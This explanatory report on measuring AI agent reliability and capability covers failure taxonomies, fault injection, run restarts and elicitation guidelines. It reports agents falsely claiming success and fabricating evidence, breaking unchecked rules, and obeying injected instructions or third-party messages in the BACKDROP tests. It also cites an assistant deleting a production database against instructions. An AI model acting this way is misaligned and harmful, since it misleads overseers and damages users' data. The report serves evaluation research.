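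Gemini 3.5 Flash also inspected less on the repair tasks, averaging 6.0 look-ups per run compared with 9.3 for its predecessor, though it inspected slightly more on the core tasks. The evidence that looking before acting makes a model more reliable is mixed, because GLM-5 also made fewer look-ups on the repair tasks than GLM-4.7, 5.0 against 6.0, yet was much more reliable. If inspection matters here, it is probably because of what a model looks at, which a count of look-ups doesn't capture.

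## What goes wrong inside failed runs

Counting passes shows how often a model fails a task, but not why. To find the cause, an evaluator has to read the failed runs, then change something and rerun the task. Reading alone can point to the wrong cause, because most runs contain several errors and many of them are harmless.

### Slips and misunderstandings

In the τ-bench task with the basic economy ticket, a model that knows what to do could still fail in many ways:

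- It writes a date in a format that the booking tool rejects (a malformed tool call).
- It cancels the old reservation and ends the conversation before booking the new one (stopping early).
- It tells the customer that the new flight is booked, although it never made the booking (claiming unfinished work is done).
- It sends the booking request again after a slow response and buys two tickets (repeating an action).
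- It books the date the customer mentioned at the start, not the one they chose later (losing track of earlier facts).
- It charges the card without the confirmation that the policy demands (breaking a stated rule).
- It gives up when a reservation lookup returns an error (not recovering from a tool error).

Each of these can happen in one run and not in the next, but a misunderstanding comes back every time. A model that believes the policy allows changes to basic economy tickets will keep trying to change the ticket, just as Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept installing the same wrong toolkit version.

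Claw-Eval, the benchmark of office work by Ye and colleagues, has clear cases of this. In the task with three people named Zhang, nine of 14 models scored zero in all three runs because they didn't ask which one was meant. In another task, which no model passed in any run, the to-do list has items due on days that the calendar shows as fully booked. The list and the calendar each look fine on their own, so a model notices the conflict only if it compares them.

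A single failed run is often consistent with both unreliability and lack of capability. A model that stops before rebooking may have slipped, or it may have interpreted the request as only a cancellation. Repeated runs help distinguish the two. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that 22.5% of model-task pairs on Toolathlon succeeded in some runs and failed in others, and treats those failures as unreliability. Counts from Anthropic's own Toolathlon tests put the share at 14% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19% for Claude Opus 4.8.

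### Tasks that failed in all three runs

Ye and colleagues read 100 failed runs from Claw-Eval's General group and agreed on eight kinds of failure. They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro assign exactly one kind to every pair of model and task that had failed all three runs. With 14 models and 161 tasks, there were 648 such pairs out of 2,254:

| Kind of failure | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information gathering | The model acted on an assumption without reading the data it had | 21.9% |
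| Wrong argument values | The tool accepted the call, but a wrong value hit the wrong record or recipient | 17.6% |
| Quality gap | The procedure was right, but the content fell short of the criteria | 17.6% |
| Instruction misunderstanding | The model solved a different task or ignored a constraint | 15.6% |
| Premature termination | The model declared the task complete without attempting required steps | 14.2% |
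| Error recovery failure | The model hit a tool error and never got past it | 8.2% |
| Hallucinated success | The model reported an action that it never carried out | 2.5% |
| Wrong tool choice | The model chose a tool that can't do the job | 2.5% |

No single kind of error dominates failed runs. Models rarely picked the wrong tool or had a call rejected as malformed. Much more often, they made a correctly formed call with the wrong recipient, which is harder to recover from because it produces no error message. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of systems in which several agents work together, found that about 75% of failures were plausible-looking but unusable answers and about 25% were explicit errors.

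The table has no row for losing track of earlier facts. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long-term personal assistants, attributes 6.4% of failures to errors in keeping the state of a task up to date and 2.0% to errors in carrying out actions. Gaps in information were the largest group for a Fable model, at 46.3% of its classified failures.

The Claw-Eval sample consists of 648 model-task pairs in which the model failed all three runs. It leaves out the pairs in which the model passed once or twice, which matter most for the unreliability hypothesis. Based on the published pass rates, there were about 450 of these. Misunderstandings are probably more common in the sample than among those 450 pairs, and slips less common, because a pair is included only if all three runs failed. The sample also represents weak models more than strong ones. Nemotron 3 Super, the weakest of the 14 models,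 contributed about 105 pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 contributed only 31.

Strong and weak models may well fail in different ways. Naik and colleagues found that 52% to 57% of stronger models' failures came from leaving out a required tool call, such as checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event. Weaker models more often chose the wrong tool or repeated a call that had not worked, and these two errors together made up as much as 58% of their failures.

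### Errors that do not cost the run

An error in a failed run may not have caused the failure. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. An evaluator who reads only the failed runs could easily blame an error that also occurs in successful ones.

An agent can break rules without losing marks. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, extracted the rules from the instructions for τ²-bench and used a language model to look for violations. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. Most often, the model wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but the grader does not check. In 11 cases, it did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old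 model, but for newer models too, breaking more rules will lower the score only if the grader checks those rules or the violations lead to a wrong result.

The published rates of false claims of success differ enormously:

- Ye and colleagues put them at 2.5% of their 648 pairs.
- *Failure as a Process* found fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs.
- Lia and Dipta found that an average of 81% of failed runs ended with a claim of success, even in a simulated world with no added difficulties. For Claude Opus 5, it was 85%.

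These studies count different things. Ye and colleagues gave each failure one label, so a run that read the wrong data and then reported success would normally count as missing information. Lia and Dipta counted every failed run whose last message claimed success, including those where the claim was an honest mistake.

A false claim is also more often a result of failure than its cause. In *Failure as a Process*, 84% of fabrication began at or after the step where the run could no longer recover. The agents usually kept working long after that step, and only 18% of failed runs ended soon after it. Repeated attempts to fix the wrong cause took up 39% of the wasted work.

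### Faults that change from run to run

Evaluators can also break something on purpose and measure how much worse a model does, a method called fault injection. Ye and colleagues gave each call to their simulated services a 20%, 40% or 60% chance of a fault. Of the faults, 35% were messages that the agent had sent too many requests, 35% were server errors, and 30% were delays of two to four seconds.

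The faults mostly reduced consistency. At the 60% setting, Claude Opus 4.6's pass^3 fell from 70.8% to 56.5%, while its pass@3 fell only from 80.8% to about 77%. Opus 4.6 was the least affected of the three models in the main experiment, where the largest drop in pass^3 was 24 points. Additional models lost 9.3 points of pass^3 and 3.1 points of pass@3 on average.

This pattern arises because each call has its own chance of failing, so two runs of the same task meet different faults, and a repeated call will often go through. At the 60% setting, 42% of calls return an error, and the other faults only delay calls. If a task needs 14 successful calls and the agent tries each one up to four times, it will get all of them through in about 64% of runs, which gives a pass@3 of 95% but a pass^3 of only 26%. Opus 4.6 kept much more of its pass^3 than this, presumably because it tried more often or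 could do without some of the calls.

Part of the drop may come from the scoring. When faults occur, a fifth of the score depends on whether the agent later gets a successful response from each type of tool that failed. A run that completes 90% of the task by another route, but never gets a successful response from the one faulty tool, scores 0.72, below the pass mark of 0.75.

### Hazards that stay in place

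Lia and Dipta disturbed their agents in a different way. For BACKDROP, they took 618 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps for things like email, payments and shopping, and added up to four hazards to each:

- a message from another person that contradicts the user's request
- text in a record that asks for an unrelated action
- a request that would require changes in an app the user's task does not involve
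- an error message that leaves it unclear whether the agent's own order or payment went through

The user's instruction and the correct result stay the same, so any lost passes come from the hazards. With all four present, the average pass rate of the five strongest models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. Here are the pass rates of some of the models, in percent:

| Model | No hazard | Unclear error only | Contradicting message only | All four | All four, best of four runs |
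|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6 | 96.2 | 45.6 | 56.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.4 | 88.2 | 35.4 | 45.8 | 61.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 64.4 | 40.2 | 33.7 | 48.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8 | 91.0 | 66.7 | 72.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5 | 79.1 | 32.8 | 29.5 | 44.0 |

Some models did better with all four hazards than with the contradicting message alone. Averaged over all 16 models, agents obeyed the message in 43.1% of runs when it was the only hazard and in 36.5% when all four were present. This may be because several strange requests together look more suspicious than one.

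All 13 models that ran each task four times lost more capability than reliability, the reverse of what happened in Claw-Eval. Opus 5 solved 96.8% of the tasks at least once without hazards and 61.2% with all four hazards. Of its 46.6-point drop, about 30 points come from solving fewer tasks and 16 from succeeding less often on the tasks it still solved. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures are 43 and 20. Fable 5.1 and Astra ran each task only once, so their drops can't be split this way.

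The two studies differ because they used different kinds of disturbance. A server error in Claw-Eval usually disappears when the agent tries again, but a misleading message remains on every attempt and in every run, so an agent that trusts it will fail each time. Ye and colleagues make the same distinction within their own benchmark. Their robustness score excludes faults written into the tasks, such as an outdated VPN help article next to a newer one that contradicts it, because a retry returns the same articles. Only two of the 14 models passed the VPN task in all three runs.

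The hazards also made the strongest models less consistent, since an agent may obey a message in one run and ignore the same message in another. "Capability loss" is a slightly misleading name for what happened, because Opus 5 could still carry out the steps of these tasks and did so when nobody interfered. It failed to recognize that the sender had no authority to change the user's request. The design may have made this harder, as most of the tasks include an added instruction to read the user's texts or emails.

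A newer model could score lower in such a world because it is more thorough, and so more likely to open the email containing the contradicting message and be misled by it. Opus 5 saw the message in 97% of runs, but Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, a much weaker model, saw it in only 54%. Across the 16 models, the correlation between the pass rate without hazards and the share of runs in which the agent saw the message was 0.97. Thoroughness alone does not explain the failures, though, because Astra saw the message in 96% of runs and obeyed it in only a fifth of those.

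### Technical faults and reworded instructions

Rabanser and colleagues tested three disturbances on their 15 models. They gave tools a 20% chance of failing, changed details of the environment such as field names and date formats, and had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways. For each disturbance, they divided the accuracy with it by the accuracy without it and capped the result at 1.

Most models scored close to 1 on robustness to tool faults and changed formats. Their sensitivity to reworded instructions varied much more, although the newest models generally did somewhat better. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a broken tool changes the task and a rewording doesn't.

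The result for tool faults seems to conflict with Claw-Eval's, but Claw-Eval's largest drops came at a much higher fault rate. Average accuracy also changes less than pass^3, which a single failed run out of three can reduce. Technical faults still lower some recent models' scores, though. In Lia and Dipta's study, the unclear error alone had almost no effect on the scores of Fable 5.1 and Astra, but it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by about 13 points and Sonnet 5's by almost 19.

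Sensitivity to wording can look like unreliability or a lack of capability. If a benchmark words a task the same way in every run and the model misreads it, the model will fail every time and seem unable to do the task. On τ-bench, the simulated customer words the request differently in each run, so the same weakness will look like unreliability.

### Restarting a run from the middle

To find the step that spoiled a run, an evaluator can save the environment and the conversation at several points, then let the agent continue many times from each. If most continuations succeed from one point and almost none from the next, the step that spoiled the run is between those two points.

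*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) applied this method to coding agents. In one run, 9 of 32 continuations from just before step 6 succeeded, but none of the 32 from just after it did. At that step, the agent ran a code search that led it to the wrong part of the program. This failure was a slip, since the agent avoided it in over a quarter of its attempts from the same position. If the cause had been a recurring misunderstanding, the success rate would have been near zero from the start.

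In the four runs that the study examined step by step, the decisive step was usually the one where the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. Language models that read the transcripts often missed this step. Older models picked the action that followed from the diagnosis. GPT-6 models came closer, but they also named a decisive step in 8 of 10 successful runs, which had none.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on 95 failed runs that annotators read in full. Errors typically occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents saw evidence of the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study estimates that returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough to prevent failure in 35 of the 95 runs. This estimate is based on reading the runs, so confirming it would require restarting them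 from those earlier states.

Restarts can also do harm if they are badly timed. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* calculated what would happen if agents abandoned a run and restarted with the remaining budget. Restarting at a well-chosen point would raise expected success from 44% to 57%. Always restarting at step 10 would lower it by seven points, because agents would also abandon runs that would have succeeded.

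### Testing one step, one fact or one repair

Testing only the critical decision takes less compute. The evaluator restores the state just before it, asks the model for its next action 50 times, and counts how often the action is right. GPT-4o's request for page 0 in ComtradeBench would suit this test. If the model requested the right page in about half the attempts, that one step would account for its mixed results. The evaluator could then compare a newer model's success rate on the same step with its predecessor's.

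If the model seems to have lacked a fact, the evaluator can supply it and see whether the run succeeds. If the run still fails, the model has some other problem. Serval did this test in its ledger experiment, where restating the true count let the model recover. The same test could be run on 35 of the 80 failures that *OptionWorld*'s reviewers examined, in which the assistant still lacked the basic facts at the deadline.

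The evaluator can also correct one error and let the agent continue. *ReplayRCA* (2026) resets the environment to just before a chosen step, carries out a different action there, and has the agent finish the task on its own, repeating this several times. Naik and colleagues intervened during the original run, using software that checked each tool call before it was sent and told the agent what was wrong, such as a missing user ID. This recovered 19.9% of failures, so in those cases the agents could do the task once they knew about the error.

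A repair test needs a control, because a failed run may succeed on a second try without any repair. *MASIF* (2026) compared resuming failed runs with and without a correction in systems of several agents. In one system that worked on math problems, resuming from the saved state without a correction rescued 42.1% of the failed runs, and correcting the faulty step brought no clear further benefit. Without the control, the corrections would have seemed to rescue a large share of the failures. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), *ReplayRCA* also includes such a control, which repeats the original action from the same point.

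A pass after a rerun may not mean that the agent solved the task. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a question about how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The web pages the agents retrieved did not contain the answer. Under two methods that gave them feedback, the agents reported this and failed the task. In a plain rerun, they answered 30%, which the grader accepted, although the agents said they had relied on general weather patterns.

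Restoring a saved state exactly is hard. *AgentRewind* (2026) has to restore both the outside environment and the agent's record of the conversation. Even a perfect copy of the files may not be enough. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), restored copies of 24 states always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 states in one comparison and 20 in another because they had not kept their position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched. For agents that operate a computer by mouse, *Lost in Recovery* (2026) rebuilds the state by repeating the saved clicks, which sometimes fails because the screen responds at a different speed.

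An evaluator could compare two versions of a model by starting both from the same saved states. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, in which an agent receives either the first one or two steps of an earlier run or everything except the last one or two. If a newer model succeeds from its predecessor's halfway point but not from its own, its mistakes lie in the first half. The test isn't perfectly fair, because the newer model has to continue from another model's notes and decisions.

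On Vending-Bench 2, such a test could start Opus 4.8 many times from a supplier's first overpriced offer. The share of continuations in which it accepted would show whether it is consistently bad at judging prices or only unreliable at this step. Repeating the test with a list of fair wholesale prices in the conversation would show whether it failed only because it didn't know them.

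## Whether reliability is part of capability

On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.8 passed slightly more tasks at least once than Opus 4.7 did, but there were fewer tasks that it passed in all runs. Whether that makes it more or less capable depends on what capability means. One view is that the capability that matters is finishing long tasks dependably, so a less reliable model is less capable. Another view treats the range of tasks a model can solve as separate from how dependably it solves them. The choice of definition affects which measure an evaluator reports and how much a lower score should reassure people worried about what a model could do.

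### One quantity or two

A time horizon combines reliability and capability in a single number, because it is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with stronger reasoning and tool use. As part of the evidence, METR read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a newer OpenAI model. It attributed 12 of GPT-4's failures to repeating an action that had not worked, but only 2 of o1's. It attributed 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's to giving up too early. Since o1 solved more tasks, its failures came from harder ones, so these counts are only rough evidence of what had improved.

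The way errors compound also supports treating reliability as capability. A model that makes a fatal error on 1% of steps passes about 37% of its runs on 100-step tasks, which looks like unreliability. On 1,000-step tasks it passes about one run in 23,000, which an evaluator would take for inability. The error rate is the same in both cases, and the model would need a lower one to complete the longer tasks regularly.

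METR still uses the horizon as a measure of capability but is cautious about what it implies. In a METR note on the limitations of time horizons (2026), one of the paper's main authors explains that people can't delegate every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon. Some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, because they depend on reliability and the results are hard to check.

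Rabanser and colleagues argue for treating capability and reliability as two quantities, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If a model always fails the same tasks, an operator who knows which ones they are can send them to a person. In the invented example with 100 tasks, this would work perfectly for the narrow model but not for the new one, whose failures are spread over all the tasks it can solve.

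The researchers also answer the objection that enough capability makes reliability redundant. They accept this for a model that always succeeds, since such a model is automatically consistent. But current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and the researchers expect this to continue because developers keep building harder benchmarks.

You can estimate a model's reliability closely from its average success rate only if that rate is near 100%. With an average of 90%, pass^10 can be anywhere from 35% to 90%, depending on how the failures are spread over the tasks. With an average of 99%, it must be between 90% and 99%.

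Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only a little over two years, while METR found that 80% horizons had doubled about as fast as 50% horizons. The two findings are compatible. Suppose a model's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%. The model has become more dependable in the ordinary sense, and its 50% and 80% horizons may both lengthen. But its outcome consistency on that task falls from 0.64 to 0, because the result is now harder to predict.

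The 80% horizon is also an imperfect measure of reliability. METR fits one curve to all of a model's results, so a model that does better on very hard tasks and no worse on anything else can get a lower estimated 80% horizon. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimates that other reasonable curves would raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%.

### Once in ten runs, or never

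If one model passes a task in 10% of its runs and another never passes it, nobody who needs the task done right the first time would use either. Under the first view, both models lack the capability.

With retries, the 10% model has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten runs and a 96% chance in thirty, while the other model's chance stays at zero. The difference also affects further training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, which makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in successful runs. In 64 runs, the 10% model would produce about six successes to learn from, but the other model would produce none, so its developers would need to start with easier versions of the task, hints or worked examples.

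Unreliability and lack of capability have different remedies, so it helps to keep them apart when explaining a drop in scores. In practice, though, an evaluator may not know whether a model can never do a task or succeeds 10% of the time, because the latter still fails ten runs in a row about 35% of the time.

Retries are also useful only if someone can pick out the successful run. Suppose a check accepts every correct result but also accepts some wrong ones, and the user takes the first result it accepts. The less reliable the model, the better the check has to be:

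| Success rate per run | Average runs needed with a perfect check | Accepted results that are correct if the check passes 10% of failures | Share of failures the check may pass if 98% of accepted results must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 1.7 | 94% | 3.1% |
| 95% | 1.1 | 99% | 39% |

For the model that never passes, every accepted result is wrong.

### Errors that retries can't repair

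On some tasks, such as proposing a business strategy or interpreting ambiguous data, there is no way to check the answer, so ten runs may give ten different answers and no way to choose among them. Taking the most common answer helps a little if the model is usually right. With five runs, a model that is right 60% of the time would have a correct majority about 68% of the time. For a model that is right only 10% of the time, a vote would usually make things worse.

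Retries are also dangerous when a failed run does lasting damage. Suppose each run has a 2% chance of deleting something important, and the user keeps trying until a run succeeds. A model with a 95% success rate would delete something important before succeeding about 2% of the time. A model with a 10% success rate would do so about 17% of the time, because it needs many more attempts.

Two agents can have the same average score even if one's failures are much more severe. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other has permanently deleted shared documents. They also cite a real incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They therefore report the severity of failures separately instead of averaging it into their reliability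 score.

Sometimes an operator can make errors reversible. An airline could let a model work on a copy of its database and transfer the changes only after checking them. Retries would then be safe for the database, but the airline still couldn't take back an email to a customer or a payment to an outside company.

### Choosing a measure for the purpose

When nobody reviews an agent's work, its success rate in a single run matters, and so does pass^k if the same request recurs. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

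Showing that a model is reliable enough to work unattended takes a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 98%, an evaluator would need 149 independent runs without a single failure, or 299 for a rate of at least 99%. METR similarly estimates in its note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Almost none of them could be faulty, since a benchmark with 2% broken tasks would make every model appear unable to reach 99%. METR therefore doesn't publish 99% horizons. If a newer model's success rate on a company's routine work fell from 99% to 97%, its failures would triple, but few public benchmarks would detect the change.

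**Work with a cheap and trustworthy check.** A programmer whose tests catch nearly all faults should look at pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts they are willing to pay for. A newer model with a lower pass@1 and a higher pass@k may then be the better choice. Human review can also serve as the check. According to Rabanser and colleagues, this is how coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes. But a reviewer's time is expensive, and according to the METR note, halving how often a person has to step in doesn't halve the work, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated.

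**Ruling out a dangerous capability.** A lower average success rate is weak reassurance when an attacker can try many times and use only the attempt that works. Suppose an older model completes a harmful task in 30% of runs and a newer one in 10%. The average has fallen by two thirds, but the chance of at least one success in thirty runs has fallen only from almost 100% to 96%. For the same reason, both checkpoints of Mythos Preview that AISI tested count as able to finish its simulated network attack, although one finished it in three runs out of ten and the other in six.

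This reasoning holds only if the attacker can make repeated attempts and recognize a success. If a failed attempt on a real network alerts its owners, the attacker may not get a second one, and the success rate in a single run matters again.

Anthropic used several of these measures in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. For hacking challenges, it reported whether the model succeeded within 30 attempts. For a set of software problems, it averaged the results of ten runs, because the safety threshold concerned tasks a model could complete "reliably".

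A third test, removing near-duplicate lines from a file, shows how much the choice matters. A run needed an accuracy score of 80% to pass. Opus 4's median score was 76.2%, so its typical run failed. But 15 of 46 runs passed, which was more than the one-fifth limit Anthropic had set, so the company could not use the test to rule out the capability.

### When a low score is reassuring

The Opus 4 card also reports that Opus 4 scored lower than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a set of AI research tasks used as a safety test (0.355 compared with 0.440). Anthropic suspected that prompts tuned to the older model were partly responsible. It based its safety conclusion on all the models scoring well below a preset limit of 0.6, not on the decline.

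Such tests have since become less useful. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model exceeds the human thresholds on all but two of its automated AI research tasks, and that the company no longer relies on them to judge risk. One exception is a forecasting task with a threshold error of 5.3. Opus 5's error was 5.68, worse than the 4.78 that Opus 4.7 had already achieved. From this task alone, Anthropic might have concluded that the newer model was safer. Instead, it based its judgment mainly on its staff's extensive daily use of Opus 5 before release, which showed that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers. It also considered a combined index of many benchmarks, which placed Opus 5 level with Claude Mythos 5.

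Anthropic still treats repeated runs differently from test to test. For biological risks, it tests several snapshots (versions saved at different points in training) and reports the highest score as an estimate of the upper limit of the model's ability. But on one biological design task, it compares the average of eight attempts with human results. That average shows what a user could typically expect, though a persistent user could get a result closer to the best attempt.

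### Failures that are easy to fix

A model may also fail for reasons that a small change would remove. METR (2024) published guidelines on elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do, that sort failures into three groups:

- "Spurious" failures have a simple, general fix. Examples are refusals, a prompt that the harness has cut short, and a model that submits its answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left.
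- "Real" failures have no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult concept, or forget its goal.
- "Tradeoffs" have a fix that would cause trouble on other tasks. A model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

Evaluators should correct spurious failures by repairing the fault and rerunning the task, fixing the mistake and letting the run continue, or counting the run as a success. Real failures in the final test stay in the score. Evaluators can either correct tradeoffs in the final test or work on them beforehand and accept what remains.

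According to the guidelines, a new model should not be noticeably worse than earlier generations at basics such as following instructions and using tools. If it is, the evaluator should first suspect the setup or the fine-tuning. Large differences between runs are also a warning sign. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task could come from an ambiguous instruction or a harness that sometimes crashes.

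METR identifies a spurious habit by looking for a failure that keeps recurring in the same direction and that an attentive person without special expertise could correct. This test can give the opposite result from repeated runs. A model that stops to wait for approval in every run would have a pass@k of zero, but METR would count it as capable. METR counts errors that vary in direction, such as overestimating the cost of an approach in one run and underestimating it in the next, as real limitations, even if the model passes some of those runs. This makes sense for METR's purpose, because a line in the prompt can often remove a fixed habit but is unlikely to remove random errors.

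The rules are meant to find the most a model could do with moderate effort, so they are deliberately one-sided. Evaluators should use the best available version of the model and must not use their discretion over reruns to lower its score. Someone choosing a model for everyday work should not follow these rules, because they would leave out of the score many of the failures that users will meet.

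METR describes the categories as reasoned guesses that it had not tested experimentally. It also cautions in its guide to autonomy evaluations that the method can still underestimate a model whose limitations don't show up as specific, fixable failures. The method can also overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly dismiss its failures as spurious.

METR's current procedure for measuring time horizons uses a milder version of this approach. METR fixes spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks, then runs each task in a separate test set six times. It checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether any run passed by cheating. The horizon depends on how often the runs succeed, so any remaining inconsistency still lowers the result.

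Anthropic tested an easy fix for giving up early on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, with 16 possible milestones per flaw. In one version, the harness told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early without complete success. This raised Opus 5's average only from 9.62 to 10.14 milestones, so giving up early explains little of what it failed to achieve.

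A protein-design experiment in the same system card is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave models 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 made two attempts at different effort settings. In one, it gave up part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs, and in the other it produced nothing. It got stuck checking its own work both times.

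Opus 5 had done about as well as Mythos 5 on shorter automated biology tests. But Anthropic judged it the less capable model in biology, partly because of the failed campaigns, and so treated failure to finish as a lack of capability. Under METR's guidelines, excessive checking is a tradeoff, which an evaluator may correct before deciding what a model can do. There were only three runs, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale. It also does not report a run in which Opus 5 was told to deliver the designs first and verify them afterwards. If that instruction were enough for the model to finish, the failed campaigns would be weak evidence about the risk from a determined user, though they would still matter to anyone who left the model to work alone.
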